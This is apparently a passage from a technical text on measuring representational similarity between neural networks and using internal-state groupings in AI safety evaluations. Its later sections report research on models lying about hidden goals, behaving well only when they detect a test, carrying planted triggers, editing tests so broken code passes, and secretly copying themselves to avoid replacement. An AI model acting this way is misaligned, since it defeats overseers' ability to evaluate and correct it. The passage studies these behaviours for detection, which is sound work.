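Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of one model's neurons and the weighted sum of the other's that correlate most strongly across prompts. It then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Mean CCA, the average of these correlations, equals 1 if an invertible linear map connects the two sets of activations.

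Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot. Let Z and Z′ hold one activation per row, with the average of each column subtracted. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) gives the definition as

$$\mathrm{CKA}(Z,Z')=\frac{\lVert Z^\top Z'\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Z^\top Z\rVert_F\,\lVert Z'^\top Z'\rVert_F},$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Take the four activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and double the first coordinate of each. Mean CCA between the original and the stretched version is 1, while CKA is 5/√34 ≈ 0.86. If the factor is 10 instead of 2, CKA falls to 0.71.

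The table shows which changes leave each score the same.

| Measure | Reordering neurons | Rotation | Scaling all entries equally | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation match: pair up neurons and average their correlations | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Orthogonal Procrustes: distance left after the best rotation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SVCCA: drop low-variance directions, then apply CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
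| Mean CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SVCCA loses some of CCA's invariance because stretching can change which directions it drops. The model's output may depend on the dropped directions, as in the earlier example of dimension reduction.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced CKA for comparing networks. It reports that CKA found consistent relationships between the layers of image networks trained from different random starting points, while CCA, SVCCA and linear regression did not. The paper also rejects mutual information as a measure of similarity, because it stays the same under any invertible map, linear or not. In language models, if different prompts almost never share an activation, each model's activation determines the prompt and therefore the other model's activation. The mutual information is then the same for any two models, however differently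 they work.

A high CKA score does not mean that one model could use the other's activations. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) examines stitching, in which a map translates one network's activations into another's coordinates and the second network finishes the computation. Rotating the translated activations leaves CKA unchanged but usually ruins the result, because the second network's remaining layers depend on particular directions. Conversely, some translations that work well have a low CKA. Researchers who want to swap states between models should therefore test the swap directly.

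### Models with identical outputs

There is a theoretical reason to ignore invertible linear maps in the final layer. After reading x, a model multiplies a vector f(x) by its unembedding matrix, whose row for token y is g(y). The score of y is f(x)ᵀg(y), and the softmax turns these scores into the next-token probabilities p(y | x).

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves that if two models of this form make the same predictions, their representations are linearly related. That is, if p(y | x) = p′(y | x) for every input x and token y, then some invertible matrix A satisfies f(x) = A f′(x) for every x.

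The proof is short. Equal predictions imply equal log-ratios between the probabilities of any token y and a fixed token y₀, so

$$f(x)^\top\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big)=f'(x)^\top\big(g'(y)-g'(y_0)\big).$$

Suppose the vectors have m dimensions and there are m tokens y whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent. Let L be the matrix with these differences as its columns, and let L′ be the matrix of the other model's differences for the same tokens. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), so f(x) = Af′(x) with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

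Such tokens exist only if the vectors f(x) span the whole space and the differences between unembeddings do too. This diversity condition is usually easy to meet in a language model, which has many more tokens than dimensions. Both models must also have the same tokens and the same number of dimensions, but their architectures may differ. The theorem covers only the last layer.

If the theorem applies, a linear probe with direction w on one model gives the same values as a probe with direction Aᵀw on the other, so every grouping that a linear probe defines exists in both models. Distances and angles may still differ, so clustering can produce different groups.

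### Models with similar outputs

Separately trained models never match exactly. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that a small average KL divergence between two models' predictions does not guarantee even roughly similar representations.

In a simple picture of their construction, a model's activations form clusters around a circle, one per label. Each cluster's direction is closest to that of its own label's unembedding. A second model has the same clusters in a different order, chosen so that no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. Lengthening the unembeddings pushes the probability of the most likely label towards 1 in both models, so their predictions converge while their activations do not change.

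| Length of the unembeddings | KL divergence | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Both models in the construction still sort the inputs into the same clusters, so a low linear similarity does not imply different classes. The classes are positioned differently relative to each other in the two models, so a linear probe that separates several neighbouring clusters from the rest in one model may have no counterpart in the other.

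Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in image classifiers with two-dimensional final representations. In one training run the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another between "automobile" and "horse". The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and mean CCA was 0.55. Equally good models can therefore differ in their representations, but these two did not make nearly identical predictions, because the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. In separate experiments on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

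The problem comes from very unlikely labels. KL divergence gives them almost no weight, but their logits still affect the geometry. Language models are prone to this problem because usually only a few next tokens are plausible. A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), therefore uses logit distance, the squared difference between the two models' logits, averaged over inputs. A small logit distance does guarantee a high mean CCA, though the guarantee weakens if the logits vary little in some direction.

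KL divergence does limit the logit distance if no probability comes too close to zero. If every probability in both models is at least some τ > 0, with τ below 1/3, then

$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\ln\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

A similar but weaker bound holds if only one of the models meets this condition. Even the stronger bound may be of little use. With 50,000 tokens, a τ of one in a billion, and a KL divergence of 0.001 nats, the bound on the squared logit distance is about 1.7 billion. The assumption about τ alone gives a tighter bound, keeping the squared distance below 86 million.

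In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher's predictions. In experiments on synthetic data and images, students trained to minimise KL divergence could match the teacher's predictions and still lose concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher. Training on logit differences preserved these concepts better. Researchers who study a distilled model in place of its teacher therefore face the risk that it groups states differently, even if it imitates the teacher well.

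### Interpretive equivalence

Two models may also use the same algorithm but store its intermediate results differently. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) examines whether researchers can detect this without first identifying the algorithm.

An interpretation here is a high-level model that is a causal abstraction of a network's computation and approximately reproduces the network's output. Any network that an interpretation describes in this way is an implementation of it. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. For the parity task, "add a and b, then c" and "add b and c, then a" are not equivalent, because some networks compute a + b and never b + c. A network with redundant parts may implement both, but equivalent interpretations must share all their implementations.

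For approximate equivalence, Sun and Toneva use the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of implementations. This is the greatest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. Nobody can list all the implementations of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a score called congruity.

### The congruity algorithm

The algorithm compares models h₁ and h₂ on one task:

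1. Find components of each model that do not affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Alter some of these components at random to create variants. Each variant should still implement the same algorithm as its original.
3. Draw two variants of h₁ and one of h₂, run them on the same inputs and record their activations.
4. Score 1 if the variants of h₁ are at least as close to each other as the first of them is to the variant of h₂, and 0 otherwise.
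5. Do the same with the roles of h₁ and h₂ reversed.
6. Repeat n times, add all the scores to get s, and compute

$$\text{congruity}=1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|.$$

If the variants of both models come from the same set of implementations, a variant of h₁ should be closer to another variant of h₁ than to a variant of h₂ about half the time, so s/n and congruity are both about 1. If variants of the same model are always closer to each other than to variants of the other model, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. With 100 repetitions, scores of 70 in one direction and 60 in the other give s/n = 1.3 and a congruity of 0.7.

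Adding the scores from the two directions can hide a difference between the models. Suppose the variants of h₁ lie at 0 and 0.1 on a line, and those of h₂ at −1 and 1. Variants of h₁ are always closer to each other than to a variant of h₂, but variants of h₂ are always closer to a variant of h₁ than to each other. The scores are n and 0, so congruity is 1, even though the first comparison separates the models every time. Researchers should report the two scores separately.

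The distance in step 4 is the error of the best linear map from one set of activations to the other, taking the worse of the two directions:

$$d_{\mathrm{repr}}=\max\Big(\inf_{\lVert A\rVert\le1}\lVert AH_1-H_2\rVert,\;\inf_{\lVert B\rVert\le1}\lVert H_1-BH_2\rVert\Big).$$

H₁ and H₂ contain the activations of all layers, and the condition on A and B prevents either map from lengthening a vector. The formal distance therefore ignores rotations but not stretching, so it would count the original and doubled activations in the first example as different.

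### Results on three tasks

The first experiment used algorithms that Sun and Toneva knew to be different. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms. Four sort the list and then check it, and two look for duplicates by counting. They compiled each algorithm into a transformer and trained 100 variants to match its internal computation. The variants had two to six layers and vectors of 32 to 2,048 entries, and all were at least 96% accurate.

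All the models did the task about equally well, but congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The score therefore reflected broad similarity as well as exact matches.

The second experiment used indirect-object identification, in which a model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit for this task and that Pythia models of various sizes share a different one. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with their outputs on a sentence in which the names were swapped. They then compared activations on 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within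 the other, and 0.13 between the two.

Two pairs did not fit this pattern. Congruity was elevated between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium, and between Pythia-410M and GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva do not know why, but suggest that the heads that copy the correct name may be similar.

The difference between the families is weaker evidence than it looks, because every Pythia model uses one algorithm and every GPT-2 model uses the other. Models in a family also share training data and design choices, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. Comparing models from one family that use different algorithms, or models from different families that use the same one, would separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the family. The permutation experiment avoids this problem, but its variants came from new training runs, not from edits to a finished model.

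The third experiment compared two tasks within GPT-2: predicting the next token in web text, and naming a word's part of speech after a few examples. Congruity across all next tokens was 0.48, which served as the baseline. Articles and prepositions did not differ measurably from it. Sentence-ending punctuation and closing brackets or quotation marks scored higher, with a medium effect size, while opening brackets and general punctuation scored only slightly higher. This fits the idea that predicting some tokens depends mainly on grammar. The baseline is higher than the 0.43 found among different sorting algorithms, so researchers should compare scores only with controls from the same experiment.

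### What the score depends on

Measuring congruity requires a list of components that do not matter for the task, but not a minimal circuit. Researchers can find candidates by patching components one at a time. However, components that seem unimportant alone may matter together, as in the ablations of MambaVision, so altering several at once could change the algorithm. An edit can also change the activations too little. Each model then stays closer to its own variants than to any other model, and congruity is near zero regardless of which algorithms the models use.

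The edits also set the level of detail at which the models are compared. Sun and Toneva prove that some fixed level is necessary. Without one, any two models with the same outputs share the trivial interpretation "compute this output from this input", so interpretive equivalence reduces to behavioural equivalence. As the swap tests showed, a single network can fit several algorithms, so "the same algorithm" has a definite meaning only at a stated level.

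Relying on linear maps can also make two models seem different when they store the same variable, because they may store it in curved shapes that no linear map aligns. With few inputs, the method can instead make different models seem alike. If each of the 200 sentences contributes one vector, there are fewer vectors than GPT-2 small has dimensions, and an unrestricted linear regression could fit almost anything. The result then depends on how strictly the method limits the size of the map.

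Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that connect similar representations with equivalent interpretations. If two interpretations are within ε of each other, their lower bound is

$$\varepsilon\ge\frac{d_{\mathrm{repr}}-(\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta)}{\mathrm{Lip}(\rho_1)+1}.$$

Here δ₁ and δ₂ limit how far each model's activations are from a linear function of its output, Δ limits the difference between the two outputs, and Lip(ρ₁) measures how strongly changes in the circuit affect the activations. But a lemma in the same paper implies that, under these assumptions, d_repr is never larger than δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ. The right-hand side is therefore never positive, and the bound cannot show that two interpretations differ. The support for congruity comes mostly from the experiments.

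### Carrying a finding from a small model to a larger one

Sun and Toneva hope that researchers can interpret a small model and apply the result to a larger one. They conclude that Pythia-160M can stand in for Pythia-2.8B on indirect-object identification, which is consistent with earlier circuit studies of both models. The linear identifiability theorem does not support this substitution, because the two models' vectors have different numbers of entries.

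High congruity is a reason to try the transfer, provided both models do the task well and the score clearly exceeds that of a model known to work differently. The algorithm and the classes of prompts it treats alike may carry over, but component locations and probe directions do not. The earlier studies also found that larger models use more components for the same algorithm. The transfer is limited to the kind of prompt used in the comparison. For sentences that only the larger model completes correctly, researchers cannot use the small model to learn which states the larger one separates.

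Researchers can test whether the small model's grouping holds in the larger one by finding a suitable site in the larger model and using the small model's classes to predict the results of swaps there. This takes much less work than interpreting the larger model from scratch and, unlike congruity, tests the grouping directly.

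## Checking for distinctions that a safety evaluation needs

A grouping of internal states can pass its swap tests and match another model's grouping, yet merge cases that a safety evaluation must distinguish. For example, two models may both deny having a hidden goal, one truthfully and the other falsely. An evaluator who groups states by the answer puts both models' states in one class and cannot tell from it which model has the goal.

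### The safety partition

The safety partition is the grouping that keeps apart exactly those cases that a given evaluation must tell apart. Write g(x) for the class of case x in a proposed grouping and s(x) for its class in the safety partition. The grouping is fine enough if, for all cases x and y,

$$g(x)=g(y)\;\Rightarrow\;s(x)=s(y).$$

A single pair of cases with the same g but different s shows that the grouping is too coarse. Like Kinney and Watson's groupings by utility, the safety partition depends on its user. For example, someone measuring honesty needs to separate lies from mistakes, which someone measuring factual accuracy can merge.

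Suppose a model summarises a set of experiments, and a user then asks whether it left out any results.

| Case | What happened | Answer | Class in the safety partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | The summary is complete | No | Accurate |
| c₂ | The model overlooked a result | No | Mistake |
| c₃ | The model dropped a bad result because its instructions rewarded good news | No | Lie |

Checking a grouping against a safety partition takes four steps:

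1. Write down the cases that the evaluation must keep apart, and how someone could establish which case holds.
2. Check whether any class of the grouping contains two of them. Here the class "answers no" contains all three.
3. If no class does, search each class for a hidden split.
4. Report what the search could have missed, including the prompts, layers and horizons it did not cover.

Step 3 can use several tools. Changing the context to remove the reward may separate c₃ from c₂, because the model may then admit the omission. A longer horizon may separate c₂ from c₁ if the user asks for a full list of results and it includes one missing from the summary. A researcher can also train a probe on labeled cases and use it to score the rest. In a targeted swap, the researcher picks two states that seem likely to differ, inserts one in place of the other, and checks whether later answers change.

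### A mistake or a lie

Because the answer is the same in all three cases, the labels must be based on something else. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compares a model's statement with its belief, defined as the answer it gives without pressure to lie, as long as that answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. A false statement is a mistake if the model repeats it without pressure, and a lie if the model then gives the right answer instead.

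In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) also accept other evidence that a model believes a fact. The conversation may state the fact clearly, for example in a tool's output, or the model may have done well in training that required it to learn the fact.

Such labels can still be wrong. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes or make it play a character. A false answer may also be a trained reflex. They compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner clearly doubts it, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. Researchers can test a model in a similar way by changing what it has reason to believe and checking whether its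 answers change accordingly.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built a test with verified beliefs. They trained 13 model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw. One treats every user as female. It uses feminine forms such as "allée" when it translates English into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. In its written reasoning, the model states both the belief and its plan to deny it, and the belief also influences its behavior on tasks it wasn't trained on.

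Cooney and colleagues asked the organisms about their hidden behaviour and, as a control, about behaviours they did not have. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers, with chance at 0.5. Three detectors based on activations or token probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on ordinary models prompted to lie, but scored 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65 on the trained organisms. A language-model judge that read the organisms' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected organisms whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

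This selection is hard to avoid because researchers can prove that a model is lying only if they can already detect the lie in some setting. The test therefore leaves out lies that no current method can detect. The model also answers the control questions correctly, so the experiment compares lies only with honest, accurate denials. A detector could do well on it and still confuse lies with honest mistakes. An evaluator who needs that distinction should add questions that the model gets wrong even without pressure.

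### Good conduct when a model detects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its good test results are weak evidence that it behaves well elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

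Developers look for this split by steering, or adding a vector to a model's activations to strengthen or suppress a property. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports steering the model in scenarios that tempt it to misbehave and in longer automated audits. According to Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the researchers used evaluation-related features, some of which had become more active during training, and contrasts such as "fiction" versus "real scenario". Suppressing these made the model mention tests less often and sometimes made its responses worse. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) reports that the model gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests, but that 8% of its responses were misaligned in one trial with one steering vector.

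The 8% figure is evidence that the standard results depended partly on evaluation awareness, but it does not estimate misconduct in ordinary use. Steering can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the targeted property, so this result, like those of swap tests, needs a control for the size of the change.

Anthropic repeated this kind of test on Claude Opus 4.6. Its system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports modest increases in some misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, and limited effects elsewhere. The card offers two explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or checking whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also check when faced with a real attacker. Mowshowitz thinks this should not be hard to test. One way would be to measure the same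 representations during real attempts at misuse. If they are as active there as in tests, the second explanation becomes more likely.

Mowshowitz also notes that steering reduced spoken awareness but had little effect on unspoken awareness, so a model may represent a test without mentioning it. In its 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's methods underestimate evaluation awareness, but it does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

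Experiments in which researchers plant a difference give a clearer check. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua et al. (2026) trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often during evaluation than in deployment. Steering made the model write code during evaluation as it would in deployment. The researchers derived the steering vector from the model before this training, so they did not need examples of the planted behaviour to find it.

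*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that outputs a marker when it detects a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero, while telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect. Steering worked less well than either kind of direct statement about evaluation. The paper suggests the deployment statement had less effect because a deployed model can also be under evaluation. A safety partition with the classes "test" and "deployment" would be badly defined because some cases belong to both.

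### A hidden objective or a planted trigger

A model with a hidden objective may behave normally in nearly every conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two model organisms that both deny having a particular goal. Only one has the goal, so only that one is lying. After the researchers removed the written reasoning, the transcripts had the same structure. A probe separated the activations for the lies from those for the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on other data, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

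A probe could pass this test by detecting a feature of one organism that is unrelated to lying. This is less likely because the probe was trained on general examples of true and false statements, not transcripts from these organisms, and because probes in a further evaluation also distinguished a model's true hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997.

In contrast, Cooney and colleagues' probes did poorly in the same setting. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 families of data, and their best probe combines activations from six layers and many tokens. The earlier failure was therefore due more to the probes and their training than to a lack of information in the activations. Better detection does not necessarily improve audits. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which an automated auditor gained no measurable advantage from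 methods that use a model's internals.

Smith and colleagues discuss models that researchers trained to misbehave only when a particular trigger phrase appears. Such a model may be following a conditioned response, without any plan to deceive. If so, detecting it would be weak evidence that the same method can detect a model that strategically hides a goal. A safety partition should separate these two cases if the evaluation makes claims about intent, but may merge them if the aim is only to find the trigger.

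A lie detector is also unsuited to finding some harmful models. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that a model trained to regard its harmful conduct as right can score nearly as honest on a probe as an ordinary model.

### A good measurement or a tampered one

Suppose a developer judges a coding model by whether a program passes its tests. The model can repair the program, or it can edit the tests so that the broken program passes. Changing the measurement instead of the thing it measures is called measurement tampering. Grouping by test result puts both cases in the same class.

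Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for good results that a model produced in an unusual way. The researcher first describes what normally happens inside the model, using trusted cases in which someone has checked by hand that the program works. The method then flags new cases that do not fit this description. Unlike a supervised probe, it does not need labelled examples of the tampering it is meant to detect.

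A simple version records the mean μ and covariance Σ of the trusted activations and computes the Mahalanobis distance of a new activation h:

$$d(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}.$$

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a state is from the mean relative to the usual variation in each direction. Suppose trusted activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The state (2, 0) has a distance of 2, while (0.5, 0.5) has a distance of about 5. The second state is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance but much more unusual.

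Distance between activations is only a rough indicator of a difference in mechanism. A program in a rare language may produce unusual activations even though the model repaired it honestly, and tampering may barely change the activations in the layer under study. A stricter version starts from an explanation of how the model gets good results in trusted cases and flags cases where that explanation fails. Erik had this use in mind when he compared swap tests. Both versions fail if the trusted set contains undetected tampering, because that tampering is then treated as normal.

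Flagging a case does not establish why the model edited the tests. It may have done so to hide a failed repair, or because it thought the tests were wrong.

### What random swaps can rule out

Rare cases are easy to miss with random tests. Suppose a class contains 10,000 states and 5 of them are dangerous, meaning that a swap with any of them would reveal harmful behaviour. The probability that 200 random swaps miss all five is

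$$(1-0.0005)^{200}\approx 0.90.$$

An evaluator who sees 200 clean swaps has therefore learned very little about states this rare. The same calculation gives a bound on the rate of dangerous states. If 3,000 random swaps all succeed, the upper 95% confidence bound is

$$1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx 0.001,$$

or 0.1%. The true rate in the example is half that, so this result would be consistent with it, and 3,000 swaps miss all five states about 22% of the time. A 95% chance of finding at least one takes about 6,000 swaps. In a million conversations with the same mix of states, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 dangerous cases.

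The calculation assumes that any swap that uses a dangerous state will detect it. If such states are detectable in only one context out of ten, 200 swaps have a 99% chance of detecting none of them.

The bound also holds only for the distribution the swaps were drawn from. Suppose a model misbehaves after one particular three-token phrase. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ such phrases, so a random sample of ordinary prompts will almost certainly not contain it. The 3,000 clean swaps are then evidence only about ordinary prompts. An average can also be high when accuracy is low on a subgroup within the sample. The parity network's accuracy averaged 94% but was 20% on negative inputs.

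A targeted search can do much better. Suppose a probe ranks all 10,000 states, and each dangerous one has an 80% chance of being among the 100 highest scores, independently of the others. The chance that testing those 100 states misses all five is then 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. The independence assumption is important here, because a probe that tracks the wrong property may miss all five together. A targeted search that finds no failures also gives no bound on the overall rate, because the tested states are not a random sample. Evaluators need random swaps to estimate the rate and targeted swaps to find rare failures, and should report the two results separately.

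### The cost of splitting too finely

Each additional split gives an evaluator more chances to raise a false alarm, so splitting every class as finely as possible is not necessarily safest, even if merging states can hide a danger. For example, the probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues detects 94% of lies and wrongly flags 3% of honest denials. If 100 of 10,000 denials are lies, the probe flags 94 lies and 297 honest denials, so only 24% of its alarms are correct. If just 10 of the denials are lies, the share falls to about 3%.

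A split between internal states may also follow the wrong property. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three models. Each model answered simple factual questions as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a response as a lie if it contradicted what the normal assistant consistently says.

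The first test kept each answer with its original prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the character. The second put true and false answers after the same character prompt. In a third test, the true answer broke the prompt's instruction and the false answer followed it. For example, the model was told to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, but the correct answer appeared in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets.

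| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Statements plus cases where instructions demand the wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

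The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means that the probe usually ranks false answers above true ones. The first four probes come from earlier work, and the last is new. In the obedience test, the earlier probes nearly always rated the wrong answer as more truthful. An evaluator who used them to split a class might separate obedient answers from disobedient ones and mistake this for a difference in honesty.

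As von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge, the new probe's perfect score is unsurprising because its training examples removed the link between truth and obedience. Its score with the same character prompt is better evidence. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe separated truth from obedience and from two other confounders almost perfectly, but scored 0.171 when all answers followed the same character prompt.

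Whether these errors matter depends on the safety partition. Someone who wants to protect users from false statements should flag a flat-earther's claims even in a role-play, but someone looking for an intention to deceive may count those flags as false alarms.

Probes can also find differences that the model does not use. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes that separated deceptive arguments from honest ones with more than 90% accuracy at best. They then repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and trained another, which revealed between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encoded deception, depending on the model. This does not show which directions, if any, affect the model's answers. Only an intervention can test that. But *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* argues that changing behaviour by steering does not imply that some prompt could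 have the same effect, so a distinction confirmed by steering may be between states that never both occur in use.

### Differences that never show in behaviour

One objection is that evaluators should ignore any internal difference that never affects behaviour. Cooney and colleagues make a version of this argument, saying that the aim is to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever a model believes. A detector of general misbehaviour could then be useful even if it didn't separate lies from mistakes. They add that a model might have a harmful goal without being aware of it, and then even a perfect lie detector would not reveal the goal.

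The objection is right about states that behave the same in every possible situation, because splitting them gains nothing for a behavioural evaluation. However, no finite set of tests on a language model can establish that two states always behave the same. States that agree on every short test may differ on a longer one, as in the six-state automaton and the next-token partition.

Safety tests can also be narrow when an evaluator describes a scenario in a few sentences and asks a model what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) examines such tests. To draw conclusions about real use, the evaluator has to assume that the answers carry over to agents, which are models connected to tools and a stream of information, and that behaviour in some situations carries over to others.

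Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a questionnaire in which a model is told that its developer will replace it tomorrow and asked whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent would have to infer the replacement from emails, chat messages and file listings, most of which concern something else. It could also choose among many actions instead of two. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary and that how well the answers carry over to real agents is an open question.

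Evidence about internal states could help fill such gaps. Cooney and colleagues argue that a single harmful action may be a mistake that is unlikely to recur, but that evidence of a harmful goal in the model would give more reason to expect further harm. However, they conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about beliefs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young likewise think model internals are not understood well enough for rigorous safety evaluation. Barez and colleagues leave open whether current mechanistic methods can handle the failures that behavioural methods miss.

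The objection is therefore most useful as a reason to ask for a concrete prediction. A researcher who wants to split a class of internal states should name a situation in which those states would lead to different behavior and, where possible, test it. The split should have low priority if no one can describe such a situation. When the situation is too rare or too dangerous to reproduce, the internal difference may be the best evidence available.

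### Distinctions without a human category

A safety partition can list only distinctions that its author has thought of. In September 2026, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in *Xeno-Interpretability*, argued that language models may also use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations. If M is the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H is the part of M that people can relate to their own concepts, then the xeno-representations are

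$$X=M\setminus H.$$

In their formal argument, every set of internal states counts as a possible property. The usual mathematical idealisation has infinitely many states, and therefore uncountably many properties. All finite descriptions, in words, formulas or code, can be put in a numbered list, so some properties have no finite description. A real computer with N possible states has 2ᴺ properties. Each has a finite description in principle, but most of these descriptions are far too long to use.

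This is correct, but it does not show that X contains anything. Most of those sets are arbitrary, and Pierucci and colleagues say that a model need not use them. The same argument applies to the positions of a thermometer needle. Any distinction that a trained network computes has a finite description, namely the network's code and weights, so properties without a finite description are irrelevant to what the network computes. The remaining question is whether people can understand that description, which we cannot determine by counting sets.

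The argument about methods is stronger. A probe needs labels, and with many other techniques, researchers start from a concept such as refusal or truth and look for a matching pattern in the activations. Even when a method starts without labels, researchers often count a result as successful only if people can name it. Researchers may therefore keep finding familiar concepts partly because of how they search.

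Pierucci and colleagues propose to look for structures that recur across contexts and have specific effects when changed, but for which researchers cannot find a stable description. The effects should exceed those of random changes of the same size, and researchers should confirm them on held-out data. The lack of a stable description is the weakest criterion, because it may only mean that nobody has found the right one yet.

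No xeno-representation has been confirmed so far. The ones that the paper describes are hypothetical, including one that would connect a deceptive promise, a musical cadence and a late branch in a computer program. The paper also discusses security incidents in which Claude models' stated reasoning may not have matched their internal states, but says that these are not evidence of a xeno-representation. The closest experimental support comes from studies it cites in which cooperating agents invented codes that worked almost perfectly but that people could barely interpret. However, a code can be hard to interpret even when the messages it carries are familiar.

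In one hypothetical case, a model treats several seemingly unrelated states as interchangeable in later computation, for no reason a person can identify. Swap tests could find such a class and establish its effects without anyone naming it. They could also show that two states with the same human label consistently lead to different actions. An evaluator could then add this distinction to the safety partition under an arbitrary label and keep the two states apart until someone explains the difference.
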